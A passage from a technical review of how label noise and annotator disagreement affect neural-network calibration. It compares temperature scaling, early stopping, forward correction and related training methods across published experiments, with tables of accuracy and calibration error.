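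This also means the encoder's underconfidence does not show whether it had memorised the wrong labels. Fitting a network's temperature on new noisy labels lowers its confidence to roughly its accuracy on those labels, even if it has memorised every training label and is almost certain of every prediction. The network is then underconfident on clean labels. Khan and Misri did not measure how many wrong labels the encoder had fitted.

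Noise in the training labels can lower confidence even without temperature scaling. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) trained models on two classes of points in a plane and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The models generally became less confident. This would be expected if they had learned the noisy posterior, in which the more likely class has a probability of at most 0.6. But the experiment did not compare confidence with accuracy, so it does not establish that the models were underconfident.

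Penso also put noise into the training labels. As the noise rose from 0% to 20%, the adaptive ECE before temperature scaling fell from 26.2% to 21.3% on chest X-rays that each showed one disease, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The networks were overconfident at every noise level, so the lower ECE means that their confidence fell more than their accuracy. However, Penso trained them with an extra layer that modelled the noise, so the result may not hold for ordinary training.

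### Before and after the network fits the noise

*ProSelfLC* provides better evidence about ordinary training because it tracks confidence over time. In its experiments, ResNet-18 and the smaller ShuffleNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise for 39,000 steps, or about 100 epochs. The paper reports accuracy and confidence separately for test images, correctly labelled training images and mislabelled training images.

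Before ResNet-18 began to memorise the wrong labels, its confidence was far below its accuracy in all three groups. The gap was larger at 40% noise than at 20%, and it peaked at about step 21,000, when memorisation began. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had dropped by a factor of ten shortly before.

These curves do not show the probability of the predicted class. They use a confidence measure based on entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes:

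$$1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the predicted probabilities}}{\text{entropy of the uniform distribution}}$$

Suppose a network gives one of 100 classes a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the others. Its confidence in the usual sense is 0.8, but this measure gives 0.69. If the network is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but this measure would make it look 11 points underconfident. The curves may therefore exaggerate the early underconfidence.

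By the end of training, both networks were overconfident on mislabelled training images and underconfident on correctly labelled ones. This was true for both measures of confidence. The study counted a prediction on a mislabelled image as correct if it matched the clean label, so memorising a wrong label lowered the accuracy. On test images, the signed gap was small, with confidence here meaning the probability of the predicted class:

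| Network | Noise | Test accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 61.9% | 63.6% | +1.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 47.6% | 48.7% | +1.1 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 20% | 60.5% | 62.8% | +2.3 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 40% | 49.6% | 47.6% | −2.0 |

The noise did harm even though the gaps were small. At 40% noise, ResNet-18's test accuracy reached 63.0% during training but fell to 47.6% by the end, about the level of its confidence. Chidambaram and Ge trained twice as long and without weight decay, and found an ECE of 51% on the same dataset with 25% of the labels wrong.

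Factors other than noise may also make these networks underconfident. An appendix to *ProSelfLC* reports an ECE of 41% after ordinary training with a different kind of noise, which took two of the five classes in each of 20 groups and swapped 40% of their labels. Multiplying the logits by eight lowered the ECE to 10%. Since this raises confidence without changing any prediction, the network must have been strongly underconfident. But only 16% of all the labels were wrong, so a network calibrated on noisy labels would be at most about 16 points underconfident on clean ones. Strong weight decay may account for some of the remaining underconfidence, since too much regularisation causes underconfidence in linear models.

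### Why the sign changes

Early in training, a network learns which labels are typical of similar inputs, and wrong labels then have much the same effect as label smoothing. Label smoothing is a training method that replaces the label's target of 1 with a slightly lower value and divides the remainder among all the classes:

$$\text{target for class } k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb 1[k = y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

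*Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) notes that randomly flipped labels have the same average as these targets. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the average target is 0.8 for the clean label and 0.022 for each other label. A network that has learned only this average therefore gives the clean label a probability of about 0.8, or about 1 − e for a noise rate of e.

Label noise and label smoothing affect confidence differently once the network can distinguish individual training examples. Label smoothing gives every example a soft target, so even a perfect fit leaves confidence below 1, whereas a noisy label is a hard target, so memorising it pushes confidence towards 1.

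Suppose that a network trained with 20% label noise has learned the general pattern and is right about 95% of clean test labels with a mean confidence of 0.80, making it 15 points underconfident. Further training on the same examples might raise its confidence to 0.99 and lower its accuracy to 80%, as it copies wrong labels onto new inputs, leaving it 19 points overconfident. If confidence and accuracy change steadily, the signed gap between them reaches zero a little before the halfway point of this further training. A network stopped there would have a mean confidence that matched its accuracy, even though it had already memorised many wrong labels.

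This explains how some experiments can find overconfidence and others underconfidence. The networks that Chidambaram and Ge trained until they had fitted the noise were overconfident, while those in *ProSelfLC* were underconfident before they began to fit it. The encoder was trained briefly, but its temperature scaling could have made it underconfident at any stage of training.

### Checking the explanation against the encoder

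If the encoder had learned the noisy posterior and every message had only one possible answer, its confidence would be about 1 − e. Khan and Misri's random procedure changed slightly fewer labels than intended, so the expected confidence values are 91%, 81% and 61%. The measured values were 7 to 9 points lower. This is unsurprising, because the encoder also made mistakes on clean labels and should have been unsure about some messages.

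A better comparison is with the accuracy the encoder would have had on noisy test labels. The formula for noisy accuracy gives this figure from the clean accuracy and the actual share of wrong labels. The calculation below assumes three possible answers per question, as in most of the tasks:

| Nominal noise | Labels changed | Mean confidence | Estimated accuracy on noisy labels | Gap on noisy labels (points) | Gap on clean labels (points) |
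|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 82.1% | 79.2% | +2.9 | −4.6 |
| 20% | 19.4% | 71.2% | 68.9% | +2.3 | −12.3 |
| 40% | 39.1% | 53.8% | 51.8% | +2.0 | −24.3 |

On noisy test labels, the encoder would have been slightly overconfident in all three runs. Its probabilities were therefore close to correct for the labels it was trained on, and nearly all the underconfidence comes from testing it on clean labels. If each question had more answers, the estimated accuracy would be somewhat lower, but the pattern would be the same. Training alone may not have produced the noisy posterior, because fitting the temperatures on noisy labels would have pushed the encoder's confidence towards the same values.

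Longer training might have changed the result. In two runs with clean labels, Khan and Misri trained on fewer examples for more epochs. With 143 examples, going from 4 to 54 epochs raised accuracy by 1.9 points but also raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 examples, going from 4 to 20 epochs raised accuracy by the same amount and ECE from 5.3% to 13.1%. They did not repeat this with noisy labels, so their experiments don't show whether the underconfidence would disappear with more epochs.

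### Recent image models

Some recent image models are underconfident even though nobody added noise to their training labels. Hekler and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet and found all three underconfident on images like those they were trained on. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and 9.4% ECE, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%.

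Unfamiliar images lowered these models' accuracy but often improved their calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, the ECE of the three models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The newer models had been underconfident, so their calibration improved partly because their accuracy fell towards their confidence, as also happened with the noisy labels in *ProSelfLC*.

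The newer models differ from the older ones in design, amount of pretraining data and regularisation. Hekler and colleagues did not test these causes separately or vary label noise. They also found that the ImageNet results did not hold on four medical datasets, where the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers. A recent model may be underconfident before anyone corrupts a label, so only a comparison with the same model trained on clean labels, which Khan and Misri included, can show how much the noise changed its calibration.

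### What studies need to report

To compare studies of label noise and calibration, a reader needs to know:

- **Training accuracy on the wrong labels.** This is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label in the data. Overall training accuracy can be misleading, since at 5% noise a network can reach 95% without fitting a single wrong label.
- **The stopping point.** The number of epochs matters, and so does the rule for choosing it. Measurements throughout training are better still, because one measurement may fall near the point where the signed gap changes direction.
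- **The test labels.** The study should specify whether they were clean or noisy.
- **The signed gap as well as ECE.**
- **Results before temperature scaling.** If the study also fits a temperature, readers need to know whether the labels used for this contained noise.

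## Evidence from data whose labels are naturally uncertain

Many real labels are uncertain without being wrong. A patient with a 70% chance of surviving for five years either survives or dies, and the label correctly records whichever happens. Annotators can disagree about a sentence because it has more than one reasonable reading. A training set still usually has one label per example, so an overparameterised network can memorise these labels just as it can memorise incorrect ones.

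### A disease with known risks

Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, built a task in which they knew the true probabilities. They took photographs of faces from UTKFace, a dataset that records each person's age, and invented a disease whose risk depends on age. They then drew at random, according to that risk, whether each person had the disease. They trained a ResNet-18 on 16,641 photographs and these outcomes, without giving it the ages or the risks.

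Early in training, the network's probabilities on new photographs were close to the true risks. Later it memorised the outcomes, and its probabilities on new photographs went to 0 or 1. In one version of the task, a 30-year-old has a risk of 45%, so an answer of 0 or 1 is wrong by at least 45 percentage points. An early-stopped network was typically wrong by about 7 points.

In another run, Liu and colleagues drew new outcomes for the same photographs in every epoch. The probabilities did not collapse, even though the network and the images were unchanged. This supports the earlier argument that certainty comes from fitting a single fixed label for each input. Liu and colleagues also prove that logistic regression with enough features per example improves at first and then collapses.

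The table gives the typical error in estimated risk, in percentage points, for five ways of linking risk to age. This error is the square root of the study's reported mean squared error. CaPE is the study's own training method.

| Risk at age z | Early stopping | Early stopping and temperature scaling | CaPE | New outcomes every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z/100 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around age 29 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
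| 0.35 + z/300 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| z/250 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 | 15.0 | 14.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |

Early stopping avoids the collapse but does not guarantee good calibration. In the first version, ECE was 12.3% with early stopping and 4.1% with new outcomes every epoch.

### Training on observed frequencies

CaPE, short for Calibrated Probability Estimation, starts from an early-stopped network and alternates between two kinds of training:

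1. In most epochs, the network trains on the observed outcomes with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. At regular intervals, it trains for one epoch on observed frequencies instead. Each example's target is the share of positive outcomes among training examples with similar predicted probabilities.

Suppose the network gives 100 patients a survival probability of about 0.7, and 60 of them survived. In the second kind of epoch, all 100 have a target of 0.6. This lowers their probabilities without giving the network any information about which patients survived.

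The starting point matters because the frequencies come from the training set. Once a network has memorised the outcomes in that set, every patient to whom it assigns a probability near 1 survived, so the target is also near 1 and does not correct the network's overconfidence. But Liu and colleagues found that using the frequencies from the beginning gave worse results, since an untrained network's predictions are essentially random.

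They also tested CaPE on three real tasks: predicting five-year survival from microscope images of lung tumours, predicting from radar maps whether rainfall would increase over the next hour, and predicting from dashcam video whether a collision would happen within about two seconds. The Brier scores below count only one of the two classes, so they are half what the earlier formula would give.

| Task | ECE, early stopping | ECE, CaPE | Brier, early stopping | Brier, best other method | Brier, CaPE |
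|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer survival | 12.3% | 9.5% | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| Rainfall | 10.9% | 5.1% | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| Collisions | 4.4% | 3.2% | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.081 |

CaPE had the best Brier score on all three tasks, but only narrowly. The cancer test set is also too small to give a reliable ECE. It has 158 images in 15 bins, or about ten per bin, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 12% by chance if survival probabilities were near 50%. The improvement on the rainfall task is more convincing because its test set has 3,000 examples, which reduces this chance error to about 3%.

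Brier scores are useful here because they track the error in the true probabilities, even when nobody knows those probabilities. If an event has probability p and the network predicts $\hat p$, the expected score is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same for every network, so expected scores differ only because the estimates differ. Liu and colleagues confirmed on the face data that the Brier score followed the true error closely and ECE did not.

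### Majority votes hide disagreement

Many people can label the same sentence, whereas a patient has only one outcome. The annotator distribution is the share of annotators who choose each label. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 labels for each pair of sentences, a text and a statement. Annotators decide whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither. For a text describing an elderly woman making a design on a loom and the statement that she is sewing, the votes split 35, 34 and 31 among the three labels.

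Most datasets keep only the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show how this distorts ECE. On part of ChaosNLI, a predictor that output the exact distribution of annotators' labels always agreed with the majority label, but its average confidence was only 75%. Its ECE was therefore 25%, worse than the 14% of RoBERTa, a trained language model. Similarly, the noisy posterior is underconfident when measured against clean labels.

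Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE on majority labels from 14% to 3%. But the average distance between its predicted distribution and the distribution of annotators' labels, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test set, so 3% was close to the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could reach.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw each test label at random from the annotator distribution, compute ECE, and average over 100 draws. This measures how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with the network.

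One illustration uses points in three clusters. Labels are certain in two of them, but in the middle cluster 70% of annotators choose one class and 30% choose another, so the majority label there is always the first class. A small network was trained on majority labels, then adjusted by temperature scaling, also with majority labels. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Scaling lowered its ECE on majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised its ECE on individual annotations from 6.3% to 9.6%.

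### Why the fitted temperature is too low

Suppose 70% of annotators choose the majority label for a group of inputs, and the network predicts that label with probability p. As in training, cross-entropy on majority labels keeps falling as p approaches 1, while cross-entropy on the annotator distribution is lowest at p = 0.7. Tao and colleagues conclude that ambiguous inputs push the fitted temperature down when the targets are majority votes, and up when the targets are annotator distributions and p is above 0.7.

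According to their proof, unambiguous inputs provide the opposing upward push on the temperature when the labels are majority votes. This is inaccurate, because any input whose majority label the network already predicts pushes the temperature down, whether or not the input is ambiguous. Only inputs whose majority label differs from the network's prediction can push it up.

The conclusion still holds under a simple condition. At temperature T, the average cross-entropy is

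$$-\frac{1}{T}\,\overline{z_{\text{label}}} \;+\; \overline{\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

where the bars denote averages over the held-out inputs. The labels affect only the first term, through the average logit of the labelled class. A lower average logit leads to a higher best temperature. Individual annotations therefore need a higher temperature than majority labels whenever the network gives majority labels larger logits on average, as any reasonably accurate network does.

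For example, suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.982 on every input and agrees with the majority label on 95% of them. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowers its confidence to 0.95, with a temperature of 1.36. If 20% of annotators dissent from the majority on every input, a random annotation matches the prediction only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time, so the scaled network is still 18 points overconfident about individual annotations. Lowering its confidence to 0.77 would take a temperature of 3.3.

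This is the same accuracy formula used for noisy test labels, but the goal is different. Penso treats the lower confidence that comes from fitting noisy labels as an error to correct, whereas Tao and colleagues treat it as correct. Which approach is appropriate depends on whether the minority labels are mistakes or reasonable judgements. Annotators' labels can include both, and Baan and colleagues call separating them an important challenge.

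### Errors on individual annotations

Tao and colleagues tested two networks on each of four datasets. Two were ChaosNLI and CIFAR-10H, the latter with about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other two, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, contain photographs of skin lesions. Individual doctors' labels were not available for these, so the researchers simulated annotators whose errors depended only on the consensus diagnosis. The skin results are therefore closer to experiments with class-dependent noise than to evidence about real disagreement.

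The table gives ECE on individual annotations, in percentage points:

| Dataset and network | No scaling | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random annotation per input | Temperature from smoothed majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
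| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.6 | 24.7 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

Unlike in the three-cluster example, temperature scaling with majority labels always helped, but much of the overconfidence remained. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that fits a full matrix to the logits, did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases when fitted to majority labels. When fitted to annotator distributions, it beat temperature scaling fitted to majority labels in every case, with ECEs from 0.7% to 8.4%.

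One random annotation per input worked about as well as the full distribution, differing by at most 0.6 points. This is because the loss for temperature scaling depends on the labels only through their average logit, and over thousands of inputs, one random label each gives nearly the same average as fifty. A held-out set with one label per item can therefore be enough, provided the labels come from randomly assigned annotators and not from a vote.

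The last column shows a workaround for datasets that contain only majority labels. It applies label smoothing to the held-out labels, by an amount equal to the average probability that the network assigns to classes other than the majority label. This assumes that the amount reflects how often annotators disagree. But if a network puts almost all its probability on one class for every example, the amount is close to its error rate, which may be unrelated to annotator disagreement. On ISIC 2019 with ViT-S/16, the method gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 when the temperature was fitted to annotator distributions.

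In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) also find, on three datasets, that most of the improvement comes from calibrating a model trained on majority labels to the distribution of annotators' labels. Retraining the model on those distributions added little. Their main dataset has 9,553 Instagram comments that five people rated as mild, moderate or severe bullying, and all five agreed on only 4.1%.

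### Does the gap grow with model size?

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to annotator distributions, for networks of several sizes. The image networks were ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The language networks were DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large, tested on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted the annotator-based temperatures on half of the test data and compared the two kinds on the other half. The gap between them is the difference in their Brier scores, measured against the annotator distribution.

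It was positive in all nine cases. On CIFAR-10H it was only 0.002 to 0.003, because people rarely disagree about those images. The gaps on ChaosNLI were much larger:

| Network | Accuracy, SNLI part | Gap, SNLI part | Accuracy, MNLI part | Gap, MNLI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 74.8% | 0.045 | 50.1% | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | 71.2% | 0.050 | 53.1% | 0.119 |
| BERT-large | 53.4% | 0.053 | 52.3% | 0.074 |

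Dogah concludes that the gap grows with size on CIFAR-10H and on the SNLI part, and sets aside the opposite trend on the MNLI part because accuracy there was near chance. But BERT-large was no more accurate on the SNLI part, so the same objection applies to the largest model in the SNLI trend. The increase on CIFAR-10H is about 0.001, so together these results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

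The positive sign is also unsurprising, since one of the two temperatures was fitted to the measure that defines the gap. The gap's size on ChaosNLI may partly reflect a difference in data. The single-label temperatures came from a separate validation set, while ChaosNLI contains only sentence pairs on which earlier annotators were divided. With those temperatures, ECE on ChaosNLI's majority labels was still 9% to 24%, so they did not fit even those labels. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same ChaosNLI items, and for DeBERTa-v3 the temperature from annotator distributions was 1.4 times the other. The ratio in Dogah's language experiments was about 2.2 to 3.5.

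### Realistic uncertainty without control over it

Unlike symmetric noise, natural labels show how unevenly uncertainty is spread across inputs. On CIFAR-10H, after temperature scaling on majority labels, Tao and colleagues found that the model's confidence differed from the share of annotators who chose the same label by about 2 percentage points on images with almost no disagreement and 18 points on the most disputed ones. The ECE for the whole dataset was 4%, which does not show this difference.

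Measuring such errors for a single input takes many labels. With five annotators, as in the bullying data, the standard error of the observed share choosing a label can be 22 percentage points. Survival and rainfall data have only one outcome per case, so researchers can check probabilities for groups of cases but not for individual ones.

Researchers also cannot vary how much annotators naturally disagree while keeping everything else the same. ChaosNLI has more disagreement than CIFAR-10H, but the inputs, classes and networks tested are also different. The larger errors on ChaosNLI therefore do not show how much overconfidence a given increase in disagreement causes.

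The networks may not have fit their training labels exactly either. Tao and colleagues used pretrained networks, and trained their image models further with weight decay. Dogah's ResNet-50 classified about 89% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of about 4% before scaling, so its mean confidence on those images was at most about 93%.

The repeated human labels in CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI belong to test and development examples, not training examples, so the networks could not have memorised those disagreements. Their overconfidence on individual annotations comes at least partly from training and calibrating with one label per example, which would be a problem even for a network that had memorised nothing. The experiment with faces is the only one of these experiments that combines uncertain training labels, known probabilities and training long enough for the network to memorise the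 outcomes.

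## Training methods meant to prevent the overconfidence

In the face experiment, early stopping kept a network's probabilities from collapsing to 0 or 1. Other methods change the loss to allow for wrong labels, or try to find and discard those labels. Researchers developed most of these methods to raise accuracy and often do not report ECE, so readers have to infer part of the methods' effect on calibration from other measurements.

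### Early stopping

When labels are noisy, early stopping aims to halt training after the network has learned the general pattern but before it has memorised many wrong labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that this can produce calibrated probabilities. Their labels are partly random because they come from a logistic model, and the model being trained has at least as many parameters as there are training examples. They measure calibration by the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. With the right stopping time, this error approaches zero as the training set grows. Without early stopping, the weights grow without limit and the error stays above a positive constant.

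In one version of the theorem, training stops when the training loss falls to that of the true weights. Because the labels are partly random, even the true weights have a loss well above zero, and a model can get far below it only by fitting the randomness. The same reasoning applies to label noise. With ten classes, 20% symmetric noise and no other uncertainty, predicting the noisy posterior gives an average loss of 0.94, so a network with a much lower training loss has memorised some of the noise.

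In practice nobody knows the true weights, so the theorem proves that a good stopping time exists but gives no way to find it. Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with weight decay. Each stopping time has a matching penalty for which the weights from the two methods differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4 and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) prove a similar result for accuracy in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*. They train a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters with noisy labels, keeping the ratio of parameters to examples fixed. As the training set grows, the classifier's error on clean labels approaches zero if training stops at the best time, but stays above a positive constant if training runs to the end. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, wider networks had about the same accuracy at the best epoch but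 higher accuracy at the last one, so they gained less from early stopping.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping usually ends training when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, but the held-out labels may be as noisy as the training labels. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) proposes stopping at the lowest error on clean labels if some are available, or when the training error has fallen to the noise rate if only that rate is known.

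A network that fits every correct label and no wrong ones has a training error equal to the noise rate, but other networks can have the same error. At 20% noise, for example, a network that fits 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones also has a training error of 20%.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) shows that noisy held-out labels are often good enough for choosing when to stop training. Under symmetric noise, accuracy on noisy labels rises linearly with accuracy on clean ones, by the formula given earlier. The epoch with the highest noisy accuracy is therefore also the best on clean labels, provided the held-out set is large. The size matters because noise shrinks the differences between epochs. With ten classes and 40% noise, a difference of 2 points in clean accuracy becomes 1.1 points in noisy accuracy, which may be hard to detect with a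 small held-out set.

Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise has this guarantee for every dataset and every set of models. When they chose a decision tree's depth by its accuracy on labels with 42% class-dependent noise, the chosen tree was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best one. But for a neural network trained on the same data, accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on clean labels peaked at nearly the same epoch.

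They then tested six losses on ten noisy datasets, stopping after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of the settings, stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, within the variation between runs. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels for some of the settings. Forward correction is the loss that uses the noise transition matrix, and it had the true matrix in these cases:

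| Dataset and noise | Loss | No early stopping | Stopping on noisy labels | Stopping on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric | Cross-entropy | 34.2% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| MNIST, symmetric | Forward correction | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | Cross-entropy | 49.9% | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric | Forward correction | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | Cross-entropy | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
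| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | Forward correction | 89.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, early stopping lowered accuracy, probably because the ten-epoch limit ended training too soon. Noisy held-out labels cannot be the main reason, because using clean ones gave nearly the same result.

Another method, Label Wave, needs no held-out data. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how much the network's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next. They observe that the changes are typically smallest just before the network begins to fit many wrong labels, so they stop training at that point.

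All these stopping rules are designed for high accuracy, but a network may not be calibrated at its most accurate epoch. Its predictions at that point may be close to the noisy posterior, which is underconfident on clean labels. In *ProSelfLC*, confidence was furthest below accuracy just as memorisation began, which is when a perfect stopping rule would end training. Early stopping can therefore replace overconfidence with underconfidence. The encoder in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* was already underconfident after noisy training, so a method that lowered its confidence further would have made its calibration worse.

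### Forward correction with the true noise matrix

Forward correction should solve this problem in principle, since with unlimited data it leads to the clean posterior. Feng and colleagues tested whether it works in practice when the noise transition matrix is exactly right. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs, with and without the correction.

Early in training, the corrected network reached a higher peak test accuracy than the uncorrected one, especially on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy then fell, and by the end it was no better than the uncorrected network. Errors in estimating the matrix cannot explain this decline. The decline is consistent with the earlier calculation that forward correction weakens the pull towards a wrong label but does not remove it.

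Toner and Storkey's MNIST results fit the same explanation. Their networks trained for at most 150 epochs, and without early stopping the corrected network was still 53 points more accurate than the uncorrected one. Correction can thus delay memorisation long enough to be useful. Combining it with early stopping gave higher accuracy than either alone.

Under class-dependent noise, the corrected loss can be lowest when the network is certain of a class other than the recorded label, but Feng and colleagues point out that training may never reach that minimum. The gradient for the logits nearly vanishes whenever the network is almost certain of any class, so a network that first becomes certain of the recorded label can remain so. Its confidence is close to 1 whichever class it settles on.

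### A frozen encoder

Feng and colleagues also tested forward correction on a model that cannot easily memorise its training labels. They froze a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. With 512 features and ten classes, the classifier has only 5,130 parameters, too few to fit arbitrary labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

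In this setting, forward correction steadily lowered ECE, and the improvement was larger and more consistent than the gain in accuracy. Feng and colleagues plot the ECE but do not list values. They take this as confirmation that correction improves the probabilities when a network does not memorise.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about preventing overconfidence. At 50% symmetric noise, a linear classifier that learns the noisy posterior would have a confidence of about 0.5 even on images whose class is obvious. The correction therefore probably fixes mostly underconfidence, while the frozen encoder prevents the overconfidence that comes from memorising the noisy labels.

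### Pretraining and mixup

To bring forward correction closer to its ideal result in ordinary networks, Feng and colleagues added mixup and self-supervised pretraining, which learns features from images without using their labels. One version, FEC, keeps the pretrained encoder frozen. The other, JEC, trains the encoder and classifier together. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, and on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from shopping websites with about 38.5% wrong labels:

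| Method | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% | 69.0% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 42.9% | 69.8% |
| Mixup | 95.6% | 87.1% | 71.6% | 52.2% | 71.3% |
| FEC (frozen encoder) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 82.5% | 61.9% |
| JEC (trained encoder) | 95.6% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 68.5% | 72.2% |

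The noise rates in the table must count replacements that match the original label, so a nominal 90% makes 81% of the labels wrong. If 90% were wrong, all ten labels would be equally likely for every image, and the network could learn nothing from them.

The frozen encoder is by far the best choice at the two highest noise rates, but it lowers accuracy elsewhere. FEC is 7 points less accurate than plain cross-entropy on Clothing1M and 5 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise. JEC avoids this loss, but it is no more accurate than mixup alone at 20% noise and less than two points more accurate at 50%. Much of its advantage over plain forward correction at these noise rates may therefore come from mixup.

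Feng and colleagues compare these methods by accuracy, so their results do not show whether FEC and JEC improve calibration. They probably do, because mixup alone more than halved ECE in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments with noisy labels.

### Several labels per image

Training on more labels per image directly addresses the cause of the overconfidence, because a network can no longer fit every label by becoming certain of one. Feng and colleagues varied the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten. They compared forward correction, using the true noise transition matrix, with perfect sample selection, which trains only on correct labels.

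As the number of labels per image grew, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily towards that of perfect selection. This is expected, because with more labels even a network that memorises the whole set learns mostly correct answers. With ten labels per image and 20% symmetric noise, the correct label is the most common one for more than 99% of the images.

Forward correction also had a markedly lower ECE than perfect selection. So removing every wrong label does not eliminate overconfidence, because the network can still assign the remaining labels probabilities near 1, as Chidambaram and Ge's networks did without added noise.

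### DivideMix and the Dirichlet-based method

Real selection methods have to guess which labels are wrong. DivideMix, a widely used method from 2020, relies on the fact that networks fit correct labels first:

1. After a short period of ordinary training, it computes the loss on each training example.
2. It fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to these losses and treats the examples in the low-loss group as correctly labelled.
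3. It discards the labels of the other examples but keeps the images, and trains on them with targets based on the network's own predictions.

In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, DivideMix reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, compared with 88.8% for JEC. But Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found DivideMix overconfident in the same setting. Their reliability diagram shows its confidence well above its accuracy on test images.

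The diagram makes the problem look larger than it is. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, overconfident bins can add at most the model's error rate to the ECE. Zong and colleagues list an accuracy of 94.4% for DivideMix, which limits this contribution to 5.6 points. Any much larger gap in the diagram must come from bins with few predictions. DivideMix may assign nearly full confidence to every prediction, but it makes so few errors that its ECE is far below the 56% that Chidambaram and Ge measured at 50% noise, although they used a different kind of noise.

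Zong and colleagues blame the overconfidence on a property of the softmax function. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so the logits (0, 2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, −2, −2) both give the second class a probability of 0.71. They argue that the second list should lead to less confidence, because none of its logits is positive evidence for a class. Their method, Dirichlet-based prediction calibration (DPC), adds a constant γ to every term:

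$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k} + \gamma}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bigl(e^{z_j} + \gamma\bigr)}$$

They recommend γ = 10/K, which is 2.5 for four classes and changes the probabilities in the example to 0.49 and 0.31. The constant sets a minimum score for every class, so the network can no longer push a probability close to 1 only by lowering the logits of the other classes. It also has to raise the logit of the class it predicts.

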